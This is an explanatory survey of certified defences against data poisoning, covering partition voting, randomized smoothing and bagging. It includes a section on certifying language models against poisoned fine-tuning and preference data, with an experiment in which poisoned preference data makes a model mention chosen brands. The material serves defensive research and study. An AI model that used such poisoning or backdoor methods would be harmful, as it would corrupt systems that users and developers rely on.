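# Certified robustness of learned classifiers and aggregation rules against data poisoning

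## What do poisoning, learned decision rules and robustness certificates mean?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone tampers with the examples that a machine-learning system learns from. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that tampering up to a stated amount cannot change a given decision. Both ideas have counterparts in systems that combine reports from many sources, such as networks of radio sensors, where an attacker who controls some sensors can send false measurements.

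*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. A 2008 attack on spam filters used spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. Filters that learned from these messages then blocked more legitimate mail.

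### Classifiers and fusion rules

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or pictures of digits into 0 to 9. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training examples, each of which pairs an input with its class, called a label. Work on poisoning must also account for the training data, so Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, define a classifier as a function f(S, x) of both the training set S and the input x, rather than the usual function of the input alone. An attacker can change the output by changing S or x.

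The definition requires that the same S and x always give the same label. Neural networks do not do this by default, because their training uses random numbers and depends on the order of the examples. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples before training and fix the random seed. Otherwise, a prediction could change between training runs even without an attacker, and nobody could prove that it stays the same under attack.

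A rule that combines reports can take the same form. Unlicensed radios may use a television channel while the licensed broadcaster is off the air, so they need to know whether the channel is free. A single receiver often gets this wrong, because distance, obstacles and fading weaken the signal by unpredictable amounts. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks*, give this as the reason why radios pool their measurements. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *When Attackers Meet AI*, placed twenty small TV receivers on a campus, twelve inside a building and eight outside. Each receiver produced one number, the average signal power on a channel over 30 seconds. These numbers go to a fusion centre, which makes one joint decision about whether the channel is free and announces it to all the radios.

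The fusion rule is the function that turns reports into a decision. It can be as simple as a majority vote, where each radio sends one bit, "busy" or "free". *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) explains that sending the measured signal strength instead uses more bandwidth and power but typically gives better decisions, especially when signals are weak. For independent one-bit reports, there is a best way to weight the votes, but it requires each radio's rates of correct detections and false alarms, which the fusion centre may not know.

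It can learn a rule from past data instead. Luo and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two classes of examples, on the first five hours of measurements together with the true state of the channels. The resulting classifier takes as input a list x of twenty numbers.

### Three kinds of attack

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has inserted, removed or altered. An attacker may want to make the classifier unreliable on all inputs or to change a single prediction. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the resulting model approves their loan. The applicant only needs to alter the training set S, not the application x.

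A false report is a measurement that a compromised sensor falsifies when a decision is being made. Training is already over, so the attacker changes x but not S. The engineering literature calls this a Byzantine attack, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish two aims behind it. An attacker who reports a busy channel as free causes other radios to transmit over the licensed broadcaster. One who reports a free channel as busy keeps other radios away and gets the channel to itself. False reports are related to attacks that alter an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. With false reports, however, the attacker can set a few of the twenty numbers to any value but cannot change the others.

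A backdoor attack corrupts both S and x. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives them a label of its choice. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label, and the attacker later adds the trigger to any input it wants misclassified. In the first backdoor attack, in 2017, the trigger was a small patch on an image. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

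These differences determine what a proof covers. A proof that f(S′, x) = f(S, x) for every slightly poisoned training set S′ holds x fixed. It therefore implies nothing about f(S, x′), where some of the radios send false reports, or about f(S′, x′), where the input contains a trigger that the model has learned.

Luo and colleagues kept the two stages separate in their experiment, where the attacker became active only in the sixth hour, after training. In real systems, the stages can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors in industrial plants that operators often retrain on data from daily operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that period, and the retrained detector then misses the real attack. A false report that an operator uses for training is therefore also a poisoned example.

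### Corruption budgets and certificates

No useful proof can hold against an attacker who may change everything, so each proof assumes a corruption budget, which is the number and kind of corruptions the attacker may make. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) lists several budgets for training data: the attacker may replace up to b examples, flip the labels of up to b examples, add up to b, or remove up to b.

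Comparing results requires knowing the unit each one uses to count changes. Levine and Feizi count insertions and removals, so altering an example counts as two changes, removing the original and inserting the new version. A proof that covers nine insertions or removals therefore covers only four alterations.

Some budgets also limit how much each corrupted example may change, for instance in the pixels of an image. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines four limits in one budget: the number of corrupted training examples, the largest change to the features of each (the measured properties that make up an input), the largest change to its label, and the largest change to the test input x. Because the budget includes changes to x, a single proof can cover backdoors. In a sensor network, the natural budget is the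 number of compromised sources, each of which may report any value.

A certificate is a proof that a decision stays the same under every attack within the corruption budget. In symbols, f(S′, x′) = f(S, x) for every pair (S′, x′) that the attacker can reach within the budget. The certified radius is the largest number of corruptions for which a given decision is proved to stay the same.

A vote among the twenty radios gives a certificate by counting alone, with no need to try out attacks. Suppose the fusion centre declares the channel busy when at least 11 radios say so, and 15 do. Changing four votes leaves at least 11 for "busy", but changing five can leave only 10, so the certified radius is four.

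The fusion centre has only the reports it receives, some of which may already be false. The count is still useful, because if at most four of the received reports are false, the honest reports differ from the received ones in at most four places and would also have given "busy". The same argument works for training data when the budget allows both insertions and removals. If the attacker can only insert examples, the proof must cover removals, because removing the inserted examples turns the received data back into the clean data.

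In this vote the radius is exact, because five changes can flip the decision. For learned classifiers it is often only a lower bound, and a lower bound of zero is always valid but uninformative. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* defines the robustness of a prediction as the smallest number of label changes that would give the test input the label the attacker wants. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on this number and a certificate gives a lower bound, and the gap between them can be wide. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes its certificates as sound but potentially incomplete, meaning that whatever they certify is true, but a failure to certify does not show that an attack exists.

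### Guarantees for one prediction and guarantees on average

Researchers call a certificate of this kind pointwise because it concerns one input. Other guarantees limit the average error over all inputs. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gave the first certified bound against poisoning, which was a bound on average error. Levine and Feizi point out that average guarantees assume that test data and clean training data come from the same distribution, and that they guarantee nothing about any specific input.

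An average guarantee suits an operator who fears a general breakdown, such as a spam filter that stops working for everyone, but it is of little use against the loan applicant. If a bank has a proof that poisoning cannot push its model's error rate above 1 per cent, the model can still make 100 errors on 10,000 applications, and the applicant needs only one. Routine monitoring has the same weakness. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, explains that overall accuracy looks normal after a targeted attack because only one input is affected, and after a backdoor attack because clean test data do not contain the trigger.

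A pointwise certificate for the applicant's own file would rule out the attack, provided the attacker stays within the corruption budget. But the bank needs a separate certificate for each file, and the certified radius may be zero for the applicant's file.

### Why proofs assume an attacker who knows the defence

Steinhardt and colleagues argue that testing a defence against known attacks can never prove it robust, because the space of possible attacks is practically unlimited and the next one may succeed. Cases recounted by Vassilev and colleagues support this argument. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another team later circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence or adjusted to its observed decisions. Those cases concern manipulation at decision time, but *Exact Certification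 of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes a similar problem with defences against poisoning, many of which work in particular scenarios but fail to generalise to new attacks.

A certificate covers every attack within the corruption budget, including those that nobody has invented yet. The defence doesn't need to be secret, because whatever the attacker knows, they must still choose some S′ and x′, and the proof covers every such pair within the budget.

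Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the clean training data in full. They cite a principle dating back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that relying on secrecy for security is poor practice, and add that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, for example, the attacker starts with no knowledge of the fusion rule and trains a surrogate model to approximate it.

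When a learning algorithm uses random numbers, hiding them from the attacker can help protect against poisoning. Gao and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows these numbers, but they also study a weaker attacker who must finish poisoning the data before the learner draws them. Training on a small random subset of the data can be enough against this weaker attacker, because the subset will probably contain none of a limited number of poisoned examples. This defence makes most predictions reliable with high probability, but it provides no certificates.

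### An unchanged decision can still be wrong

A certificate proves that a decision stays the same, not that it is right. A spam filter that labels every message as legitimate, whatever its training data, has an unlimited certified radius because no amount of poisoning changes its output, yet it catches no spam. Gao and colleagues explicitly define the guarantee to cover both correct and incorrect predictions, since it is usually uncertain which of a learner's predictions are correct. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) defines "prediction stability" without reference to the true label and treats correctness separately, as ordinary error.

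Balcan and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, certify that a prediction is correct despite poisoning, under stated assumptions, but their learner must sometimes decline to answer. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, show that the learner has to abstain on an input x if two of the classifiers it may choose from both fit the training data perfectly but disagree about x. This makes the guarantee empty for a very flexible family of classifiers, so they propose a modified definition that still allows useful guarantees.

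Poisoning experiments more often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least a stated size. An invented test set of five inputs shows how certified accuracy depends on both correctness and stability.

| Test input | Prediction correct? | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 7 |
| B | yes | 4 |
| C | yes | 1 |
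| D | yes | 0 |
| E | no | 9 |

Ordinary accuracy is 80 per cent (four out of five). Certified accuracy is 60 per cent at a radius of one, because D no longer counts. It falls to 40 per cent at a radius of four, where only A and B still count, and to zero at a radius of eight. Input E has the largest radius but never counts, because its certified decision is wrong.

An attacker with four corruptions cannot push accuracy on these five inputs below 40 per cent, and actual accuracy under attack may well be higher. As Levine and Feizi point out, certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of corruptions for each test input, whereas an attacker who poisons a single training set would have to cause errors on both C and D with the same four corruptions.

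## How does voting over separate parts of the training data limit what poisoned examples can do?

A vote among twenty radios has a certificate because each compromised radio controls only one vote. Ordinary training has no such limit, because the model learns from all its examples together and any one of them might influence any prediction. Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), adds a limit by dividing the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part and having the models vote. A poisoned example can then change at most one model's vote, so the certificate again follows from counting votes.

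### Deep Partition Aggregation step by step

The defender first chooses the number of parts, k, and a hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns an example into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and divide the sum by k. The remainder is the number of the part that the image goes to. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 100,007 goes to part 7.

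Next, the defender trains one base classifier on each part, using a procedure that always produces the same model from the same examples. Each base classifier then predicts a class for a given input, and the class with the most votes wins, even if it has fewer than half of them. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed numbering.

Inserting a training example changes the contents of exactly one part, and so does removing one. The other parts stay the same, and so do the models trained on them and the votes they cast. The proof does not try to work out how much one poisoned example could do to the model in the affected part. It assumes the worst, that the model may now vote for any class the attacker likes. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the winner loses one and the runner-up gains one, so the vote margin shrinks by two. The certified radius is therefore half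 the vote margin, rounded down, with a correction for ties:

r = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋

Here n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, and the maximum runs over every other class c′. The correction t_c′ is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 models cast 30 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 6 for "deer". If "cat" wins ties, the radius is (30 − 14) / 2 = 8. Switching eight votes from "cat" to "dog" would produce a 22–22 tie, which "cat" still wins. If "dog" wins ties, the radius is (30 − 15) / 2 = 7.5, rounded down to 7. "Deer" is 24 votes behind "cat" and does not affect the radius.

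An altered example still counts as two changes, because its new pixel sum may move it from one part to another and so affect two models. A radius of 8 therefore covers four altered examples, and a radius of 7 covers only three.

### Why the models must stay separate

The proof fails if adding one example can affect parts other than the one it joins. Suppose the defender assigned examples by their position in a file, the first to part 1, the second to part 2 and so on. An attacker who inserted one example at the top would push every later example into the next part and could change all 50 models. A hash avoids this because it depends only on the example's content.

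The models must also be trained separately. Sorting the examples and fixing the random seed make training reproducible, and both must be done within each part. Levine and Feizi use the part's number as the seed. If the seed depended on the size of the whole dataset, for instance, a single insertion could change every model.

Such leaks are easy to miss. Levine and Feizi found one in the published image-classification code they built on. The code rescaled pixel values using constants computed from the entire training set, even when it trained a model on a small subset. One inserted image would have changed the constants for every model, so Levine and Feizi computed separate constants for each part.

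Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) generalize the requirement in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. Their theorem divides a dataset into items that the attacker can corrupt and items known to be clean. The rule that assigns an item to a part may use the clean items and the item itself, but no other corruptible item. The items need not be statistically independent, so the method also works on networks of linked records. A defender could also assign data by source, so that everything from one sensor goes into the same part.

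The defender can only count votes from models trained on the data received, which may already contain poison. The certificate still holds because the budget allows both insertions and removals. Suppose the received data give "cat" 30 votes and the other two classes 14 and 6, and "cat" wins ties. The clean data would also have given "cat" if at most eight insertions and removals separate the two sets.

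### The certificates of 2021

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image collections: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object) and a German collection of 39,209 traffic signs in 43 classes. They summarised each test by a median, which is the number of insertions or removals at which certified accuracy is 50 per cent. Their figures, published in 2021, were the first certificates of this kind against attackers who may insert and remove whole examples.

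| Images | Parts (k) | Accuracy of the vote, no poisoning (%) | Average accuracy of one base classifier (%) | Median (insertions or removals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85 | 76.97 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36 | 49.54 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16 | 56.39 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65 | 35.17 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52 | 23.20 | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20 | 73.94 | 20 |
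| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90 | 35.64 | 4 |

The radius cannot exceed k/2, because switching half the models can overturn even a unanimous vote. Large radii therefore need many parts, but each additional part leaves fewer examples for every model. Handwritten digits are simple enough that a model trained on about 20 of them is right half the time, and thousands of such models are accurate when they vote together. With photographs, a model trained on 50 examples is right less than a quarter of the time. Going from 50 parts to 250 on CIFAR-10 raises the maximum possible radius from 25 to 125, but the median radius falls from nine to five because the vote margins shrink sharply.

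The 509 changes are about 0.85 per cent of the MNIST training set, and the nine changes are less than 0.02 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set.

Actual robustness may be higher than the vote count alone guarantees, since a single poisoned example will rarely give an attacker full control of a model. For label flips, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) tightens the bound by combining the vote count with a separate certificate for each base classifier.

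### When only the labels can be poisoned

Sometimes the defender trusts the images but not their labels. For this case, Levine and Feizi propose SS-DPA, a version that uses semi-supervised learning, which trains on many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones. Each base classifier may learn from all the images but sees only the labels in its own part of the data.

The defender sorts all the images and assigns them to the parts in turn, which makes the parts equal in size and helps the weakest models. Assigning images this way would be unsafe if the attacker could insert images, but flipping labels cannot change the order. A flipped label stays in its part and can change only one vote, so the radius counts label flips directly, and an alteration no longer counts as two changes.

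Levine and Feizi train one network on the unlabelled images, because training a thousand models on the full collection would take too long. The network learns to describe each image by a list of useful features. For photographs and traffic signs, each base classifier is a simple linear model trained on these features and the labels in its part. With 1,000 parts, a CIFAR-10 base classifier is trained on just 50 labels but is right 75.83 per cent of the time, compared with 23.20 per cent in the ordinary version.

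The 2021 median certified robustness was 645 label flips on MNIST, 392 on CIFAR-10 and 176 on traffic signs. The best earlier method reached fewer than 200 on MNIST and 175 on CIFAR-10.

The most extreme experiment involved distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, with a single label in each of the 13,007 parts. The images form two clusters even without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which cluster is which digit. Accuracy was 95.5 per cent, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8 per cent of all labels.

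Almost all of this gain over the ordinary version depends on the images being clean. All the base classifiers share the features, so an attacker who could also insert images might corrupt every vote at once, and the proof would no longer apply.

Voting also requires many labels, because they are divided among the parts. Gosch and colleagues tested the method on Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to assign each paper to one of seven subjects. Only 843 papers had labels for training. With 80 parts, each model got about ten labels, and the vote was right for about 40 per cent of papers. A single model trained on all the labels was right for 79 per cent.

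The remedy is to create more labels inside each part. The procedure first spreads the existing labels along citation links to neighbouring papers, then trains a provisional model and adds its most confident predictions as further labels. Both steps use only the labels in that part and links assumed to be clean, so a flipped label still affects only one vote. Accuracy returned to between 70 and 80 per cent on most of the networks tested.

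Poisoned links are harder to handle. When Gosch and colleagues divided the citations among more than about 30 parts, the vote did worse than a model that ignores citations and so is immune to false ones. Adding artificial links between papers that probably share a subject made the vote useful again, but this works only where linked items tend to belong to the same class. When the attacker can corrupt both labels and links, the smaller networks can be divided into only about ten parts, and almost no predictions are certified against even one change.

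### Finite Aggregation

In Deep Partition Aggregation, the attacker can always target models that vote for the winning class, and each one that switches to the runner-up reduces the margin by two votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this targeting less efficient by letting the models' training sets overlap.

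The defender splits the data into k × d small groups and copies each group into d of k × d training sets, following a fixed pattern. Each model still learns from about 1/k of the data. An example now reaches d models instead of one, but there are d times as many models, so it can still influence 1/k of them.

Overlapping sets can help because the d models sharing a group may disagree. In a toy example from the paper, six models trained on separate parts cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote and create a 2–2 tie. With overlapping sets and d = 2, there are twelve models, which cast six votes for "cat" and two for each of the others. If no two models sharing a group both vote "cat", one poisoned example can at most remove one "cat" vote and add two "dog" votes, so "cat" still wins by five to four.

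The theorem applies this accounting to every group. For a given rival class, a group's potential damage is the sum over its d models of 2 for each vote for the winner, 1 for each vote for a third class and 0 for each vote for the rival. The prediction is safe from r insertions or removals if, for every rival, the r largest of these sums total no more than the winner's vote margin over that rival, minus one vote if the rival wins ties. A group's damage is at most 2d, when all its models vote for the winner, and the simpler formula assumes this maximum for every group. The new bound is therefore never worse than the old one applied to the same models.

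With d = 32, certified accuracy rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST. The largest gains on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, also with d = 32, were 3.87 and 4.77 points. Accuracy without poisoning barely changed. The gains for individual images are small. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the finer accounting gave 38 per cent of test images a larger radius, by an average of 1.18 changes. The method requires training d times as many models.

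Certified accuracy assumes that the attacker can poison the data differently for each test image, so it understates the accuracy guaranteed when the same poisoned data is used for the whole test set. Wang and colleagues also measured this gap. For ordinary partitioning of CIFAR-10 into 50 parts, certified accuracy against one insertion or removal was 67.85 per cent, while the guaranteed accuracy was 68.79 per cent when the same change applied to every test image. The gap may grow with more corruptions, but their method of calculating it then becomes computationally demanding because it must check combinations of affected groups.

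### Run-Off Election

Another way to get more from the vote is to use the models that chose neither of the two leading classes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) holds two rounds of voting. The first is an ordinary vote that selects the top two classes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. A neural network already computes a score for every class, so the second round needs no further training.

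In the earlier example, "cat" has 30 votes, "dog" 14 and "deer" 6, and ties go to "cat" before "dog" and "dog" before "deer". If all six "deer" models score "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the second round 36 to 14. Switching eleven votes would only produce a tie, which "cat" wins, so the radius in this round is 11 instead of 8.

The attacker now has other routes, however, and the certificate must cover them all:

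- It can knock "cat" out in the first round. Both "dog" and "deer" must then overtake "cat", which takes 14 changes in this example. Rezaei and colleagues compute this number step by step, because each switched vote closes one gap by two and the other by one.
- It can lift "deer" into the second round past "dog" and then make it beat "cat". If the "dog" models are evenly split between "cat" and "deer", "cat" leads "deer" by 37 to 13, and this takes at least 13 changes.

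The route that needs the fewest changes sets the certificate, so the certified radius is 11. But a second round can also reduce the radius. If all 14 "dog" models scored "deer" above "cat", "cat" would lead "deer" by 30 to 20, and the formula would certify only five changes.

The second round helps on average, particularly against larger attacks. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and, for the overlapping sets, d = 32.

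| Method | 5 changes (%) | 10 changes (%) | 15 changes (%) | 20 changes (%) | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 58.07 | 46.44 | 33.46 | 19.36 | 1 |
| Finite Aggregation | 61.31 | 50.31 | 36.03 | 19.93 | 32 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation with run-off | 59.80 | 49.09 | 36.04 | 21.30 | 1 |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 62.56 | 52.55 | 38.83 | 21.97 | 32 |

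The run-off alone matches overlapping sets at 15 changes and beats them at 20, with 1/32 of the training. In another comparison, with k = 250 and d = 16, training took about 3 hours for the run-off method and 47 hours for Finite Aggregation on the same graphics processor. The run-off sometimes does slightly worse against very small attacks, which Rezaei and colleagues attribute to the second-round votes of models that did not recognise the image.

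They also report gains of up to 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, mostly from a "boosted" version that trains several models on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores into a single vote. On CIFAR-10 with 32 models per part, boosting alone gives a certified accuracy of 46.95 per cent at 20 changes, and adding the run-off raises this only to 47.61. The effect of boosting is also uncertain, because going from 16 to 32 models per part raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 25.97 to 46.95 per cent but added only 0.3 points on traffic signs at 22 changes.

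### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of about 50,000 rather than making a single choice among ten classes, and each choice affects the ones that follow. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend partitioning to this setting in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divide the fine-tuning data, which a developer uses to adapt an existing language model, into separate parts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each. The copies vote on the next token, the winning token is added to the text, and all copies continue from there.

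A stability certificate guarantees that no token changes. The radius for a single token is, as usual, half the vote margin, but it holds only if the earlier tokens stay the same, because otherwise the copies would be continuing a different text. Ghitu and Wicker therefore take the smallest radius among all the tokens up to that one. Within that radius, the attacker cannot change the first token, so the copies are continuing the same text when they choose the second token, and it cannot change either. The same reasoning applies to each later token.

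Stability is often more than a user needs. Poisoning that makes a reply about cleaning a worktop begin with "To" instead of "You" is harmless, but poisoning that makes the reply recommend mixing bleach with ammonia is dangerous. A validity certificate guarantees only that the attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output.

The two radii can differ widely. Suppose 20 copies choose the first token of a reply to a dangerous request, and 10 vote for "I", 9 for "Sorry" and 1 for "No". The margin is one vote, so the stability radius is zero. Suppose also that the harmful reply would begin with "Sure", which has no votes. After six changes, "Sure" has at most six votes, and "I" and "Sorry" still have at least 13 between them. One of those two must then have at least seven, so "Sure" cannot win and the attacker needs a seventh change. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation,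 performs this calculation in general. It takes votes from the leading token until that token ties with the second, then from both until they tie with the third, and gives every vote it takes to the target.

Their largest experiment tested an assistant that operates software tools. They divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each part. They counted as harmful any valid tool call other than the one the assistant had chosen. In the median test case, an attacker would need to make at least 249 changes to the training data, or about 0.5 per cent of it, to produce a harmful call. This is close to the ceiling of 250. Because insertions and removals each count as a change, rewriting one example can again count as two.

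The vote chose the right tool in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning, so many of the certified choices may be wrong. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pre-trained model, so poison in that model could affect every vote.

Running 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel removes the delay but needs far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median fell to 163 changes.

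Certificates for free text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences between pairs of replies, used to make assistants helpful and harmless, into 20 parts and tested three models with one to four billion parameters. Against nine changes to the data, plain voting guaranteed the first token for 10 to 46 per cent of prompts, and the run-off method for 42 to 62 per cent. Even with the run-off, the guarantee covered an average of about eight tokens against one change and roughly one token against nine.

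Validity certificates reached further in tests where the researchers gave the models the beginning of a harmful reply and measured for how many tokens the proof could rule out the next harmful token. The average was 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 to 9 against nine. A collective certificate, which considers 100 prompts together, raised the figure for nine changes to between 21 and 23 tokens, because one poisoned dataset has to succeed on many prompts with the same few changes. But it guarantees a result only for the group and does not identify which prompts are safe.

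The copies can also vote on whole phrases instead of single tokens. With five-token phrases, checking validity takes about a fifth of the computation, and the guarantees are similar. Much longer phrases would split the votes, because copies that agree in substance still word their replies differently. Phrases later in a reply were often more robust than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the copies tended to settle into the same stock refusal, which is easy to certify but not always useful.

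They also attacked the system with far more poison than any of these certificates cover, altering about 10 per cent of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would prompt the model to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks. The attack succeeded up to 48.9 per cent of the time against a single model and at most 5.73 per cent of the time against the 20 voting copies. This suggests that voting can help well beyond the certified radius. However, each copy had only 250 training steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so part of the difference may be because each copy had learned less. The attack was also an existing one that had not been adapted to a voting defence.

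## How does randomising the training data produce a guarantee?

Partition voting fixes in advance which model each training example can influence, whereas randomised smoothing determines this at random. The defender trains many models, each on a randomly altered copy of the training data, and chooses the class with the largest share of their votes. If a few poisoned examples hardly change the distribution of altered copies, they cannot change the vote shares much either.

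Researchers first used randomised smoothing at decision time, adding noise to many copies of an image and taking a vote over the classifier's predictions. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the mathematics works for any function, including the whole procedure of training a model and then classifying one input. For that function, the noise is added to the training set, so the certificate covers poisoning.

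### The hypothesis-testing argument

The clean training set makes some altered sets more likely than others, and a poisoned training set gives a slightly different pattern of probabilities. Call these two distributions P and Q. The defender can estimate the vote shares under P and has to work out how far they could move under Q. The proof has four steps:

1. Collect every altered training set that leads a model to vote for the winning class. The collection has a known probability under P, say 80 per cent, but the defender does not know which sets are in it.
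2. Assume that it contains the sets that poisoning makes rarest. Rank all possible sets by the ratio of their probability under Q to their probability under P, and take sets from the bottom of the ranking until they add up to 80 per cent under P. Their total probability under Q is the lowest share the winner can have after poisoning.
3. Do the opposite for the runner-up, taking sets from the top of the ranking. This gives its highest possible share.
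4. If the winner's lowest share is still above the runner-up's highest share for every Q within the corruption budget, the decision is certified.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) guarantees that this ranking finds the true extremes. It describes the best possible test for guessing which of two distributions produced an observation. Here, the observation is one altered training set, and the two distributions come from altering the clean data and the poisoned data. A learning algorithm also turns an altered training set into an output, so it can be treated as such a test, and poisoning cannot shift its votes by more than the best test could detect.

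### Random subsamples

The simplest way to randomise the training data is to discard most of it at random. In bagging (bootstrap aggregating), each base classifier learns from s examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n available. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging, an old method of improving accuracy, also gives certificates.

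If the attacker alters r of the n training examples, each draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n, and a subsample of s draws misses them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. With 60,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and subsamples of 100, the second probability is (1 − 100/60,000)^100, or 84.6 per cent.

The four steps are easy to carry out in this case. Subsamples without any altered example are equally likely under P and Q. The other 15.4 per cent of the probability moves from subsamples containing the original examples to subsamples containing the poisoned versions. At worst, every model trained on one of those original subsamples voted for the winner, and every model trained on a poisoned one votes for the runner-up. The winner then loses 15.4 percentage points and the runner-up gains 15.4, so the decision is safe if the vote margin is more than 30.7 points. As in partition voting,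 the margin shrinks by twice the share of models the attacker can affect.

The table shows how the size of the subsamples affects the result, again for 100 altered examples out of 60,000.

| Subsample size (s) | Subsamples without poison (%) | Vote margin needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95.1 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 84.6 | 30.7 |
| 300 | 60.6 | 78.7 |
| 1,000 | 18.9 | impossible |

Smaller subsamples are less likely to include poisoned examples, but they make each model less accurate. Choosing the number of parts in partition voting involves the same trade-off.

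The size of the guarantee also depends on the kind of corruption. For a vote margin of 90 points and subsamples of 100, the formulas of Jia and colleagues certify 357 alterations, 386 insertions or 1,365 removals. Removals are the least harmful because they make some subsamples impossible without creating any new ones. If the attacker can only insert examples, the limit is 1,365 rather than 386, because the certificate starts from the received data and must cover the removals that would undo the insertions.

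Jia and colleagues count an altered example as one change, whereas Levine and Feizi count it as two. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1 per cent against any combination of 100 altered, removed or inserted examples. They used 1,000 models, each trained on 100 images.

They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because some learning algorithm with the same vote shares would fail with one more poisoned example than the radius allows. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about how the models behave.

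### Sampling error

Unlike a certificate from partition voting, one from bagging always has some chance of being false. The proof concerns the vote over all possible subsamples, of which there are 60,000^100 in this example. The defender can train models on only a small random selection of these and must estimate the true vote shares from them, and that estimate may be wrong.

Jia and colleagues allow for this by replacing the winner's observed share with a cautious lower limit and the runner-up's with an upper limit. Suppose all 1,000 models vote for the same class. If the defender accepts a 0.1 per cent risk of error for this one image and divides it among ten classes, the lower limit is 99.1 per cent. To keep the same total risk across 10,000 test images, the defender must also divide it among the images, which lowers the limit to 98.2 per cent. With subsamples of 100, this reduces the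 largest possible radius from 414 alterations to 393.

The loss is small, but the calculation requires knowing the number of predictions in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that an online service may make predictions indefinitely, so its total risk keeps growing. If each certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, a million predictions could produce about 1,000 false certificates.

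Wang and colleagues also compared published results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Partition voting certified more than 46 per cent of test images correctly against 10 poisoned examples and about 34 per cent against 20, with no risk of error. Random selection certified less than 40 per cent and less than 25 per cent respectively, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

The comparison somewhat favours partition voting, because its two figures come from different systems, one with 50 parts and the other with 250. The 50-part system certified only 19.36 per cent against 20 changes, below the 25 per cent limit given for random selection. The random methods also cover a broader range of attacks, since they count an altered example as only one change. For inserted examples, which Wang and colleagues consider the most practical threat, the budgets are equivalent.

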